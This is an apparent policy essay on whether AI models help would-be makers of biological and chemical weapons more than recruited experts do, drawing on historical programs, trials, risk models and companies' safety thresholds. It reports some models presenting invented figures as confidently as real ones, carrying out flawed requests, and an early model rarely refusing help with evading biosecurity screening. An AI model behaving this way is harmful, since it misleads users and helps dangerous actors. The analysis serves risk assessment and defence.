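| Hands-on demonstration | Can show a technique and correct the learner | Mostly text, with comments on photographs | Expert, clearly |
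| Doing the work itself | Can work at a desk and in a laboratory | Can design, calculate and write, but needs someone to do the physical work | Expert in the laboratory, often the model at a desk |
| Cost | Salary, travel and often a household to support | Tens of dollars for weeks of advice | Model, by far |
| Availability | Few suitable people, each in one place at a time | Available at any hour to many users at once | Model, unless its maker cuts off access |
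| Loyalty | May believe in the cause, or quarrel, cheat and defect | Has no commitment to the cause and no personal motive to betray it | Unlike a person |
| Risk of exposure | Approaches, travel and payments can alert the police | No stranger to approach, but the company may detect misuse | Unlike a person |
| Refusal to help | Usually agrees or refuses once | May help with one request and refuse the next | Unlike a person |
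| Judging the advice | Past work gives some evidence of ability | Gives correct and invented figures with equal confidence | Neither is easy to check |

An AI model's breadth matters because groups often recruited experts from the wrong field. Aum Shinrikyo needed a bacteriologist, but its recruit, Endo, was a virologist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Endo would have been well placed to benefit if he had been willing to admit what he didn't know.

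Models can also do a growing share of the desk work. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard DNA-copying procedure 79 times as efficient. The data scientist's essay *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) points out that neither of the big novice studies tested what happens when a novice designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. A hidden group using trained staff would have to either recruit them or deceive them, as Khan's network deceived its Malaysian factory workers.

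The difference in price is enormous. The heaviest user in Active Site's trial went through 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million tokens of output, and less for input. Even at the higher rate, eight weeks of that person's use would cost:

1.4 × $40 = $56

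Even al-Qaeda's tiny weapons budget would have covered that cost many times over. Saving a salary is a minor benefit for a state. A small group may save more by not having to support and hide another person.

The Mossad tried to frighten Egypt's rocket engineers into leaving, which would not work on a model. But a model has no stake in whether the project succeeds. Outside testers found that Mythos 5 often detected a flaw in a request and carried it out anyway. A committed expert might have stopped and argued, although Aum's experience shows that committed people can also hide bad news from their leaders.

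The company behind the model is a bigger problem for a weapons program than the model's indifference. Anthropic, for example, uses automated filters and threat intelligence to counter the use of its models for weapons work. A group that relies on a public model is getting advice through a company that is trying to stop it. Libya was in a somewhat similar position when it was buying from the Tinners after they had begun working with the CIA. Software that runs on the group's own computer would avoid this problem, since no company would see the questions.

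When Hambali's relative at the microbiology institute turned down Sufaat, Sufaat lost that source of help. A model's safeguards, by contrast, apply to each request separately, and they vary between companies. Bergen, in CTC Sentinel, cites tests of 27 models by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, in which a third of the models gave real help with planning a mass-casualty attack or making a weapon for one. In Zhang's study, 89.6 percent of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

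Active Site and Anthropic both removed safeguards for their trials, so those figures show what people could learn from the models without them, which may be much more than an ordinary customer could. The figures also don't describe every current model. Anthropic now sells Fable 5.2 to the public with strong biology safeguards, and offers the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5.2 for biomedical work to organizations that pass its checks. In a post about the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic said its assessments showed the model could give a malicious user significant uplift.

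Models and experts are hardest to compare on whether users can tell good advice from bad. Perón could not check Richter's claims, and a novice has much the same difficulty with a model. In Zhang's study, novices using models were right only about 45 percent of the time when they said they were 100 percent confident. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5 presented figures with equal confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them. Users of Mythos 5.1 who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

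Several experts who tested Mythos Preview felt that it helped most in the areas they knew least. One warned that this might be partly because people miss mistakes outside their own field. That is a good reason to distrust a novice's praise for a model, and perhaps some of the experts' praise too.

Models have one advantage here, because second opinions are easy to get. Iraq could compare the accounts of three former MAN employees only because it had found all three. Anyone can put a question to several models, and about half of Zhang's participants who had models expressed uncertainty when they compared the answers. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't reveal which. Agreement can also mislead, since models that learned from the same publications may repeat the same mistake.

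A model might be more useful for checking a hired expert. Current models can often do the kind of rough calculation that Balseiro used against Richter, so a government with no one like him could at least ask a model for one. This would expose an obvious fraud sooner, though it would help less with someone like Endo, whose weakness was in practical work.

### Islamic State trainers and Boko Haram

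A hired expert and a model can also work together. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University published a study based on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group. According to Bergen's summary, the interviewees had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and Islamic State members had trained them in person to use it. None of this involved CBRN weapons.

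These accounts come from people who had left the group and may not be typical of its members, and the accounts don't show how much the attacks or explosives improved. But the Islamic State evidently thought its allies needed a teacher as well as access to AI. Anthropic similarly gave each biologist in its crop-disease exercises a partner who was good with AI. Active Site's novices, by contrast, had four hours of general training and then had to manage for themselves.

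If such teaching makes a large difference, the laboratory trial may have underestimated what a well-coached novice could do. The coach would be a new kind of recruited expert, much easier to find than a microbiologist because the skill is common and has nothing to do with weapons. A secret group would still have to trust the coach. Boko Haram had less of this problem because its trainers came from an organization it already knew.

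## Whether AI mainly helps those who cannot recruit experts

Boko Haram had members, money and an ally willing to send teachers. Much of the public worry about AI and weapons concerns people with none of these, who want to kill on a large scale, don't know how, and could not find an expert to help them. The case for worrying mainly about such actors without experts has four premises:

1. Few people know how to make a weapon that could kill thousands, and hardly any of them want to.
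2. Governments and groups that can recruit such people already have most of what an AI model could offer.
3. For everyone else who wants such a weapon, lack of know-how is the main obstacle.
4. A model can supply enough know-how to overcome it.

If all four premises hold, most of the risk that AI adds comes from actors without experts. The argument is weak for nuclear weapons, because a group without fissile material cannot build a bomb however well it understands the design. It is more plausible for biological and chemical weapons, which AI companies also concentrate on.

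### People who know how and people who want to

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, argued that only a small percentage of people could develop any given chemical or biological weapon, and that even fewer would also want to. If a model could advise as well as an expert, one person would no longer need both the skill and the motive. Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, helped develop the approach behind AI companies' safety policies and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, said terrorism is rare because most people don't want to do it, and "they're busy."

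Yet many of the people who have used biological agents were trained, including Bruce Ivins if the FBI was right. This could mean that skill and malice go together more often than Karnofsky thinks, or that lack of skill stopped everyone else. Carus's survey fits the second explanation, since untrained people showed an interest in these agents but hardly ever used one.

The objection that the two populations can cooperate is harder to answer. Someone who wants a weapon doesn't need to know how to make it if they can hire, convert or frighten a person who does. Stalin's government did this on a large scale. Terrorist groups, including the wealthy Aum Shinrikyo, tried it and mostly failed. The premise therefore holds up well for violent groups and individuals, but much less well for governments.

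### What recruiters already have

The claim that those who can recruit experts already have most of what an AI model offers is the weakest of the four. Perón, Aum and al-Qaeda all had scientists but still lacked know-how they needed, and a model might have supplied some of it.

It seems that a group can have scientists and still gain a great deal from AI. These employers could be classed as actors without experts, since none of them found the right person. But any group that turned out to benefit from AI could be reclassified in the same way, which would make the claim that AI mainly helps those without experts true by definition.

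Governments may gain too. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes one warning threshold for novices and another for "moderately resourced" state programs. A model would cross the state threshold if it let several such programs make chemical or biological weapons at least as well as a well-funded team of top experts could in 2023. Karnofsky suggests that using AI might be easier and less risky for a secret project than recruiting leading scientists.

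History supports him about the risk, since colleagues, foreign intelligence services or inspectors learned of the specialists who worked for Iraq, Egypt and Iran. Getting help from a model avoids the risk of exposure through a recruit's former colleagues or visa application.

For familiar weapons, though, a government could usually have obtained the know-how some other way, so a model mostly gives it time and secrecy. This argument fails if a model lets a government build something that no expert it could hire would know how to make. Karnofsky thinks a deliberately engineered weapon could do much more damage than a natural pandemic. He also counts accidental release among the dangers, so one such state program could pose more danger than a great many novices, even if its leaders never meant to use the weapon. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that its model could not yet replace a world-leading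 specialist, so this is still mainly a worry about future models.

### What else a novice lacks

Novices lack more than know-how. Active Site gave its trial participants a working laboratory and an inventory of supplies. A real plotter would have to obtain both without alarming a supplier, a landlord or a relative, and then keep working through months of failure.

Karnofsky accepts much of this. He notes that tight enough controls on materials and on services such as DNA synthesis could make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. The novice he has in mind also has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, which rules out many people who might want to do harm.

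Many people who could make a biological weapon might choose not to. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim a virus, and vaccinating one's own side beforehand would reveal the plan. A group with a political goal would therefore usually choose something else. This argument applies less to people who want indiscriminate death, as Asahara eventually did. Such people are rare, but even a few could be enough to carry out an attack.

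Know-how also matters more for some weapons than for others. The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* focuses on weapons whose cost lies mostly in technical expertise, because those are the ones AI could make cheaper. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research suggests that biological weapons fit this description, although the knowledge she describes includes hands-on skill and the ability to run a team.

Other obstacles keep a novice's chance of success low, but they don't cancel the effect of better know-how. Suppose a novice has a one in ten chance of getting the materials, a one in ten chance of persisting long enough, and a 1 percent chance of mastering the technique. If a model raises that last figure to 20 percent, the overall chance changes as follows:

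0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 without the model, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 with it

These figures are invented and treat the three obstacles as independent. On these figures, a novice would still fail 499 times out of 500 but would be twenty times as dangerous as before. The objection is therefore a good reason to think the total risk is small, but it is weak evidence that novices account for little of the increase.

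### How much a model can teach

So far, models have greatly improved novices' written answers, but the one sizable laboratory trial found no clear improvement in how many novices completed the work. People with training are better placed to benefit, because they spot more errors and may need help with only one step.

Trained users may therefore become dangerous first, and a warning system triggered only when novices succeed could come too late. But even if biologists gain from AI several years before novices do, novices might still eventually account for most of the added risk, because there are so many more of them.

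There is also little sign that the newest models have suddenly changed the situation. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers found that OpenAI's latest flagship was highly capable in biology, but that the changes from earlier models were mixed and showed no distinct jump.

Karnofsky proposed an experiment in which one group of novices could message a human expert, another group had no such help, and both attempted a safe laboratory task. If novices advised by a virologist still failed, better chatbots probably wouldn't help them much either. If they succeeded, researchers would still need to find out how close models had come to matching the virologist. Active Site's trial had no group advised by a human expert, so it can't show whether its novices failed because the models gave poor advice or because written advice is not enough.

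### Comparing the trained with the untrained

Righetti (2025) quantified the comparison in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by the research organization GovAI. The report models individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. It assumes a future AI model that coaches people through laboratory work and helps them plan an attack.

Righetti estimates the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could make such a virus, and the yearly chance that a capable person would try. Multiplying these estimates gives the expected number of capable people who would try each year.

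| | Share able to do the work, without and with AI | Capable people who would try each year, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 20% and 40% | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 1% and 11% | 0.006 | 0.132 |
| Everyone else | 0.1% and 1% | 0.002 | 0.040 |

Without AI, biology PhDs account for about half of the total. With AI, the total rises from 0.017 to 0.190. People without a biology PhD account for about 95 percent of that increase, even though Righetti assumes that a capable PhD is several times as likely to make an attempt as a capable graduate. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the willingness of the two less trained groups to try. Without that assumption, they would still account for about 90 percent of the increase.

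However, the model's most disputed assumption is the ten-point rise among graduates, which Righetti chose as a scenario to examine, not as a forecast. If AI doubled the share of PhDs who are capable but raised the graduates' share by only one point, from 1 percent to 2, and did nothing for everyone else, PhDs would account for most of the increase. With willingness unchanged, the two groups would contribute equally if the graduates' share rose by 1.5 points.

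No existing trial could detect a change that small. In Active Site's trial, one more person finishing would have raised the completion rate of a 77-person group by 1.3 percentage points. A study can therefore find no significant effect on novices even if novices account for most of the added danger.

The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack at 0.15 percent without the AI and about 1 percent with it, but the range for the second figure runs from 0.15 percent to 13 percent. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1 and 0.6 percent. The model also leaves out governments and larger organizations, so it can be used to compare trained people with untrained people, but not to compare either group with a state.

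### Four kinds of actor

State programs have the least need of a model for familiar weapons, but the most resources to exploit one for new weapons. Libya's experience suggests that advice can do little for a badly run program. We can only guess what a model would have changed there, but with one in 1997, Libya's engineers could have asked about their drawings and failed tests every day instead of waiting for occasional meetings with Khan. They might have got a centrifuge through its first test before 2000. A model might also have warned them that they were overpaying.

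An AI model could not have delivered the missing parts or made Libya's scientists come to work. The regime had ignored its own official's warning about the shortage of trained people, and could just as easily have ignored one from a model. Libya would probably still have had no working plant in 2003.

A funded group with some scientists could gain more. This is also conjecture, but Endo could have consulted a model about the parts of biology he didn't know, without having to admit his ignorance to Asahara. Asahara could have used one to check whether Endo's reports made sense, and might have learned years earlier that the program was producing nothing dangerous.

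Endo and Asahara might not have asked a model for help. Endo had reasons to hide his failures, and Asahara liked people who told him what he wanted to hear. Even with a model, the cult would still have been afraid to use ordinary suppliers and would have rushed its work. Its chemists could already make sarin without one. A model might have improved the biological program only from hopeless to poor, but even that is worrying in a group with hundreds of millions of dollars and a leader who wanted to bring about the end of the world.

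A lone expert gains less from AI, at least in their own specialty. Someone like Ivins already has the training, equipment and access, and could be extremely dangerous without AI. A model could still help with neighboring fields and answer questions that might make a colleague suspicious. There are few such people, but each starts much closer to success than a novice.

A novice working alone has the most to learn, and would still be the furthest from a working weapon after learning it. Even a professional, such as the doctor arrested in Gujarat, can be close to a novice in the relevant work. Most such people would fail even with excellent advice, but they matter because there are many of them and almost none could get that advice from a person.

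Of the four, the funded group probably gains most per actor from current models. Novices could contribute more in total if models become good enough at teaching that even one or two in a hundred succeed where they would have failed. States are the most likely to use a model's help to make something worse than existing weapons. The original argument is therefore right that states gain little for familiar weapons, but it too readily extends this to everyone else who has scientists.

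### Whom the companies' thresholds describe

AI companies have to decide which of these actors to plan for, because their safety policies base stronger protections on what a model would let a particular kind of person do. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* effective from July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential.

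The higher threshold concerns well-resourced teams working on new weapons. Anthropic gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. A model meets the threshold if it lets such a team do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 that referred explicitly to moderately resourced state programs, and revised the threshold for new weapons in May 2026. The current wording could describe a rich terrorist group as well as a state.

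OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) draws a similar line. Its "High" level covers a model that meaningfully helps novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create known biological or chemical threats. It identifies terrorism by nonstate actors as the danger at this level. Its "Critical" level covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process for a known one without human help. OpenAI commits to safeguards before releasing a High model, and to halting development of a Critical one until it has specified adequate protections.

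OpenAI may change these definitions. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after a model neared its critical threshold for cyberattacks. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, still list separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities.

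Google DeepMind also focused on amateurs at first, and its 2024 framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, described a model that significantly enabled "a non-expert to develop known biothreats". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps "critical" levels for severe risks and adds lower "tracked" levels for CBRN risks that become significant sooner. It also raises the standard for protecting models against theft, with measures aimed at insiders and well-resourced nonstate actors, according to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In July 2026 the company's Helen King said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that its models had not reached a critical level, and that it would not launch a model at that level without appropriate protections.

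Anthropic and OpenAI both set one threshold for models that help less skilled people make known weapons and another for models that help highly skilled people make new ones. A group like Aum fits neither neatly, since it had graduates in the wrong fields trying to make known weapons. A model that could teach an undergraduate could presumably help Endo, so the lower threshold would cover him eventually. But models might be able to help him well before they could teach an undergraduate, and a company that tested only on novices would miss that.

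The thresholds also don't specify how many novices a model must help. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High level because it could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. This gap is serious because in Righetti's model a difference of a point or two determines which group adds more risk. Karnofsky's version is at least more specific, since it requires that the person have a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

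### Whom safeguards must stop

If novices are the main concern, safeguards have to stop a very large number of people with little skill and little money. Refusals, automatic filters and account bans work fairly well against them, because a novice who gets no answer usually has no expert to ask instead. Having more than one layer helps. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without its separate filters, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI corrected the model, and the versions with full safeguards had refused such requests throughout.

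A novice's one alternative is another company's model. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival. Google also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This reasoning is sound for each company individually, but it gives the least careful company a lot of influence over the others' safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has promised to keep its existing level of protection for chemical and biological weapons whatever competitors do.

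Groups with scientists, and lone experts, pose a different problem because their questions can look like ordinary research. Filters strict enough to stop them would also obstruct a lot of legitimate biology. Companies therefore offer fuller access to users they have checked, which keeps out most novices and probably most terrorist groups. These checks would not have kept out Ivins, because his job would have made him look like a legitimate user. For someone like him, monitoring how he uses the model matters more than the initial check.

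Defending against states requires protecting the model itself, because a government that stole it could run it without any filters. For its higher threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make theft and misuse difficult even for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself will extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats, but it says it cannot promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

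Denying a model to a weapons program is valuable even if the program could hire an equally useful expert without delay. It sends the program back to recruiting, which carries a greater risk of exposure. A group like al-Qaeda would have to keep asking its members' relatives for a microbiologist, and a relative may refuse or call the police.

Delaying a weapons program by even a year or two can help, because programs often end for reasons unrelated to their technical progress. War stopped Iraq's in 1991 and al-Qaeda's in 2001, and Libya gave up its program in 2003 while still waiting for parts. Delay helps least against a patient government that can train its own people at home or send them abroad to study, as most nuclear states did.

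## How many actors want such weapons and lack experts

Safeguards against novices are worth more if many people would otherwise misuse a model, but nobody has counted those people. The relevant actors want a CBRN weapon, lack the know-how, and have no realistic way to recruit someone who has it. Records of past attempts, studies of extremists' education and a model of lone attackers give a rough idea of how many there are. For biological weapons, they suggest between one serious attempt every few years and a few attempts a year worldwide, mostly by people without the relevant training.

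### Three filters

Few people want such weapons, even among terrorists. The teaching text *biological warfare and bioterrorism* notes that few terrorists have considered biological agents and fewer still have seriously tried to develop them. Easier methods often kill more people. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot dead 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. Peter Bergen points out in CTC Sentinel that this was about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

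In a GovAI report, Righetti used the size of online communities to estimate that about 330,000 Americans hold beliefs, such as hatred of humanity or hope for an apocalypse, that might justify an epidemic if taken to an extreme. By the same estimate, about 27,000 of them would accept the extreme version, and together they would make about one attempt every ten years. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and membership of an internet forum is a poor measure of conviction. But such a steep drop from belief to action is plausible, because few people in any movement act on its most violent ideas.

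How many people are stopped by lacking an expert depends on the weapon. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a University of Maryland database of people who used or tried to use CBRN materials. Twelve of those who acted alone killed at least five people each, and 203 in all. All twelve had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. They presumably chose materials they could already handle. Such people have no expert but don't need one, so an AI model would add little to the danger they pose.

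The third filter is the hardest to measure, because no database records whether a plotter could have found an expert. When a scientist refuses to help and tells nobody, the approach goes unrecorded.

The filters also affect one another. People who expect to fail are less likely to start, so a model that improved the odds of success could also make more people want to try, and counts of past attempts cannot include them.

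### What the incident counts include

The Maryland research center, START, also keeps a database of events. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*, its databases are the largest public ones on ideologically motivated CBRN cases. In the event database, Righetti found 581 attempts to obtain a weapon, 263 of which succeeded. The success rate was much lower for biological weapons and for people acting alone.

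| | Attempts | Weapon acquired | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CBRN weapons | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| All CBRN weapons, individuals only | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Biological weapons | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Biological weapons, individuals only | 48 | 10 | 21% |

That leaves 104 failed attempts to get a biological weapon since 1990, or about three a year. Individuals made 38 of them, about one a year. Most of the 48 attempts by individuals, failed or not, involved toxins such as ricin, which are poisons that living things produce. Only 13 involved anything else, or fewer than one every two years.

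Carus's survey of the twentieth century gives a smaller number. Righetti counted 14 cases in it in which terrorists were interested in a biological weapon, and in eight of them they acquired one. The other six are weak evidence that few actors want such weapons and lack experts, because Carus called the inventory "clearly incomplete" and could substantiate only 27 of the 54 alleged terrorist cases he examined.

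Some plots in these records failed because the police arrested the plotters or the plotters lost interest, so the number of failures doesn't show how many actors lacked experts. Some of the successes were also very modest. In 2006 and 2007, al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch set off bombs containing chlorine. These chemical weapons required little chemistry, and chlorine is widely available in the region for treating water. According to CTC Sentinel, Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the blasts killed people but the chlorine did not. These bombings caused one of the database's three main peaks in attacks.

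Binder reports a newer total of 593 events up to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. At least 43 percent of those attacks took place amid an insurgency, where a group may hold territory and have more resources than an ordinary terrorist cell. The totals also count events rather than actors, and a single group in China was responsible for 22 events in 1998.

The database omits many cases. Its researchers use only public sources, where quietly abandoned plots seldom appear, and the police may not disclose foiled ones. War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, noted that the database leaves out criminal cases and those with purely personal motives. That excludes many of the poisoners in Carus's survey, who often had training. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced an earlier version with 517 events up to 2017. The researchers keep finding older cases,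 so the increase since then comes partly from better searching.

An attack is easier to notice than an abandoned experiment, so the records miss some failures. This makes the success rates look too high and the number of people who wanted a weapon look too low. The undercount may be very large for ricin. Righetti counts about eight publicly reported incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists believed that more than ten people a year there intend to use it, which would be at least thirty times the public rate.

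However, an average since 1990 probably overstates how often people have tried recently. Binder finds that ideologically motivated events have generally declined since about 2000, and that 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Excluding toxins, the database has no biological attack or attempted attack after 2011. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 CBRN plots, and in 12 of those cases they went on to plot with conventional weapons. These plotters still wanted to kill but no longer wanted a CBRN weapon enough to keep trying. Some might have continued if a model had helped them past whatever stopped them.

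### Which degrees extremists have

Many terrorists are well educated. In 2006 Bergen and Swati Pandey examined 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks, including September 11, the 2002 Bali bombings and the 2005 London bombings. All the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel also describes a later study, by the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog, of 335 jihadist, right-wing and left-wing terrorists. Engineering was again by far the most popular subject among those who had been to university.

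These figures imply that at least 21 of the 79 attackers had a technical education. But Bergen and Pandey chose attacks that had succeeded on a large scale, so the people in their sample were probably more capable than members of a typical terrorist group. An engineering degree is also more useful for building a bomb than for growing bacteria.

A rough calculation shows how seldom a technical degree is the relevant one. Righetti estimates that the world has about 20 million science and engineering graduates with enough money to attempt an attack, and about 150,000 people with a biology doctorate, laboratory training and enough money. If terrorists with technical degrees resembled other graduates, the expected number of such biologists among the 21 would be:

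21 × 150,000 / 20,000,000 ≈ 0.16

A group would need about six times as many technically educated members to expect even one with a doctorate. A doctorate is a strict test, however. The Rajneeshees managed with a nurse and a laboratory technician, although their task was much easier than causing an epidemic.

People who pursue CBRN weapons may not resemble other terrorists. In the Maryland database of individuals, which includes criminals, the most common educational or professional field is medicine, including pharmacy. Degrees in microbiology and chemical engineering are also prominent. Binder found educational information for only 148 of the 541 people. Of these, 54 had some postgraduate education, 51 had some undergraduate education, and 43 had neither.

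Of those whose education is known, 71 percent had been to university, but these people make up only 19 percent of everyone in the database. The true share could be anywhere from 19 percent to somewhat above 71 percent. News reports are probably more likely to mention a plotter's education when it is impressive, which would make 71 percent too high. Binder judges that, overall, the people in the database "generally lack significant chemical or biological skills or experience".

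The second filter therefore removes few of the people who want a biological weapon, even though many of them are educated. A degree may help more with the third filter, because graduates are more likely to know a biologist. But al-Qaeda had many graduates and still could not find the right expert.

### A model of lone attackers

Righetti's model of lone attackers is the most explicit attempt to quantify the first two filters. In the model, lone attackers include groups of up to five people, and an epidemic is an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. Its AI scenario describes a future AI system.

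The table below gives the inputs for each level of education, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses where the report gives usable ones. The last two rows give the expected number of capable attempts a year, calculated by multiplying the inputs. A capable attempt is one by people who could do the laboratory work and would not be stopped.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else with enough money |
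|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 (40,000 to 400,000) | 20 million (10 to 40 million) | 200 million (100 to 400 million) |
| Able to do the laboratory work, without AI | 20% (5% to 50%) | 1% (0.1% to 4%) | 0.1% |
| Able to do it with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would avoid being caught or stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try each year, per million, without AI | 0.3 (0.03 to 3) | 0.03 (0.003 to 0.3) | 0.01 |
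| Would try each year, per million, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Capable attempts a year, without AI | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |
| Capable attempts a year, with AI | 0.0121 | 0.0436 | 0.0132 |

In Righetti's summary table, the label for the fourth row's figures is almost certainly a mistake. It describes people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the report's text treats the same figures as the chance of getting through. The text gives biologists the higher figure because they can more easily pass for legitimate researchers.

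For science and engineering graduates, the calculation is:

20,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.33 × 0.03 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.002 without AI

20,000,000 × 0.11 × 0.33 × 0.06 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.044 with AI

Together, the three groups would make an expected 0.009 capable attempts a year without AI and 0.069 with it. That is about one every 115 years without AI and one every 15 years with it. People without a biology doctorate account for 0.054 of the 0.060 increase, or 90 percent.

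Some of that increase comes from the assumption that AI doubles the share of less trained people who try. If that share stays the same, capable attempts rise by 0.032 a year, and people without a biology doctorate account for 0.026 of this, or 81 percent. With or without the doubling, they account for a smaller percentage of the increase than in the earlier comparison, which left out the chance of being stopped, because biologists in the model are twice as likely to get through.

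Many people would also give up. Righetti counts people as trying only if they make a serious effort for at least a month, and assumes that about half drop out with each doubling of the time required, or a little sooner. About 32 percent would still be working after three months, and 8 percent after a year. In a survey of experts, the median answers implied that, without AI, 63 percent of the graduates' successes would come from people who worked for at least a year. So to make a large difference, a model would have to help people succeed within the few months before most of them give up.

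### Why the published figures are different

The published yearly chances of 0.15 percent without AI and 1.05 percent with it are lower than 0.009 and 0.069 mainly because most capable attempts would fail to start an epidemic. Righetti puts the chance that one succeeds at 20 percent, with a range from 10 to 40:

0.0087 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0017, or 0.17%

0.0688 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0138, or 1.4%

The first result is close to the published one, but the second is about a third too high. Much of that gap arises because the report's summary table gives people without a biology doctorate a 33 percent chance of getting through, while its detailed tables use 26 percent. With 26 percent, the results are 0.16 and 1.1 percent.

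The remaining difference comes from rounding and from how Righetti combined the estimates. A computer ran the model 100,000 times, drawing each input from a range. Each range has a few possible values far above the rest, so multiplying one typical value for each input does not usually give the middle result of the runs. The lower figure of 26 percent also reduces the less trained groups' share of the increase, but only from 90 percent to 88.

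The six subject experts who reviewed the model disagreed with Righetti most about how many people AI would make capable. Their median estimate rose from 75,000 to 350,000 people, while Righetti's rose from 89,000 to 981,000. The five forecasters who also reviewed it thought somewhat more people would try.

The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before giving their own numbers, so their general agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. A larger survey asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters who had not seen Righetti's estimates. On the most comparable questions, its median estimates rose from about 0.3 percent to about 2 percent a year. Those questions also covered epidemics from laboratory accidents, which may explain why the answers were higher.

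### How much depends on the rate of intent

The share of people who would try is the least certain input. To estimate it, Righetti drew on the 13 non-toxin cases in the Maryland database and on a review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who looked for organizations that might have tried to cause a pandemic if it had been feasible. Hadshar found one strong case since 1970, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists, a large budget and far more than five members, so it is weak evidence of how often a lone novice would try.

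If the rate changes by a factor of ten for everyone, the number of attempts also changes by a factor of ten, and each group's share stays the same. But the shares change a great deal if the rate changes only for biologists.

| Rate of trying | Capable attempts without AI | Capable attempts with AI | Share of the increase from people without a biology PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower for everyone | One in about 1,150 years | One in about 145 years | 90% |
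| As in Righetti's table | One in about 115 years | One in about 15 years | 90% |
| Ten times higher for everyone | One in about 12 years | One in about 18 months | 90% |
| Ten times higher for biology PhDs only | One in about 16 years | One in about 6 years | 47% |

In the last case, AI would no longer mainly help people who lack expertise. A tenfold increase for biologists is also within Righetti's range. Bruce Ivins may be the only suspect with a relevant doctorate in a fatal bioterrorist attack in recent decades, and one person is too few to calculate a rate from.

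There are good reasons to think the rates in the table are too high. One of the comparisons behind them is the rate at which Americans have plotted to kill their president. An appendix to the report counts 32 plots since the Second World War, in an adult population that averaged about 175 million. Over 79 years, that comes to:

32 / (175,000,000 × 79) ≈ 0.0023 per million people a year

The main text gives 0.1 per million, about forty times as much. The difference seems to come from confusing a rate of one in 400 million a year with 32 plots in 400 million years of adult life. The appendix ends with a best guess that one person in a billion, or 0.001 per million, would seriously pursue epidemic terrorism in a given year. That is a thirtieth of the rate the table uses for graduates.

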